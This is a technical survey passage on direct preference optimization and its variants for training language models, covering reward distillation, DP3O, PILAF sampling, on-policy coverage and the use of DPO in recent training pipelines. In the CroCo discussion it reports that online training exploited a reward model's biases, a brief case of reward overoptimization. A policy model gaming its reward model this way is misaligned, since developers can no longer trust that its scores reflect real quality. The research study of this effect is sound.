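A developer can use an explicit reward model without generating any text during training. In reward distillation, which Adam Fisch and coauthors proposed in 2024, the policy learns to match a reward model's scores. For each pair of responses, the loss is the squared difference between the two rewards' margins:

[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β·gap]²

Here r is the explicit reward and the gap is y₁'s log-ratio minus y₂'s. If the reward model scores y₁ higher by 2 and β is 0.1, the target gap is 20 nats. A single label no longer pushes the gap toward infinity, because the reward model's finite scores determine the target. Fisch and coauthors also train against several reward models at once to allow for errors in any one of them.

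Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, concludes from controlled experiments that the explicit preference model is a key reason iterative DPO beats offline DPO. Zhang's method, DP3O, replaces DPO's all-or-nothing labels with a preference model's probabilities, which also gives the loss a finite optimum. Zhang proves a tighter bound on generalization error for DP3O than for DPO with ordinary labels.

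Distillation restores the protection that an underfitted reward model gives RLHF, but it does not restore the KL term. If training uses only the responses in the dataset, other responses remain unconstrained.

### Online DPO and the choice of samples

Online DPO restores more, but the usual version doesn't follow the RLHF objective exactly. The DPO loss flattens at large margins, so pairs that the policy separates widely count for less than they do in the RLHF objective, even if the policy ranks them wrongly.

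Shi and colleagues analyze PILAF, an exploratory sampling scheme that corrects for this. It draws some pairs from the current policy as usual. For the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy moved further from the reference and one from a version moved less far. These pairs tend to have larger margins, and with the right mixture the extra sampling compensates for the weaker gradients. If the implicit reward is already close to the true one, the online DPO gradient then points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL-penalized true reward. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the fit is poor.

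Coverage also changes when the policy generates its own training data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes the simplest version, in which each batch of pairs comes entirely from the latest policy. Convergence is fast only if the batch size exceeds a threshold that depends on coverage.

Fresh samples can also make results worse. *CroCo* (2026), which adapts language models to other languages, compared online and offline DPO using the same external reward model. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the improvement. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable. The proposed explanation is that online training repeatedly exploited the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model's scores only once, to build the dataset.

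This is ordinary reward-model overoptimization, the risk that comes with restoring an explicit reward. Tang and colleagues saw a milder version, in which the proxy model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Fresh samples let the reward model score the current policy's outputs, but they help only if those scores are accurate.

### Direct methods in current training

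Developers now often use DPO as one of several training stages. Olmo 3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, without DPO. Reinforcement learning has an advantage on tasks with checkable answers, because a program can score each new response.

DPO remains attractive where generating responses during training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it instead of online reinforcement learning to train a research agent. It has a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, then pairs the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives about 21,000 pairs. *NaturalFlow* (2026) applies offline DPO to simultaneous speech translation, using AI-generated feedback.

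Developers of systems like these still need something to judge responses, but they can run it once, before training begins, which saves most of the cost of RLHF. However, nothing scores the responses the policy learns to write later unless the developers stop to sample and check them.
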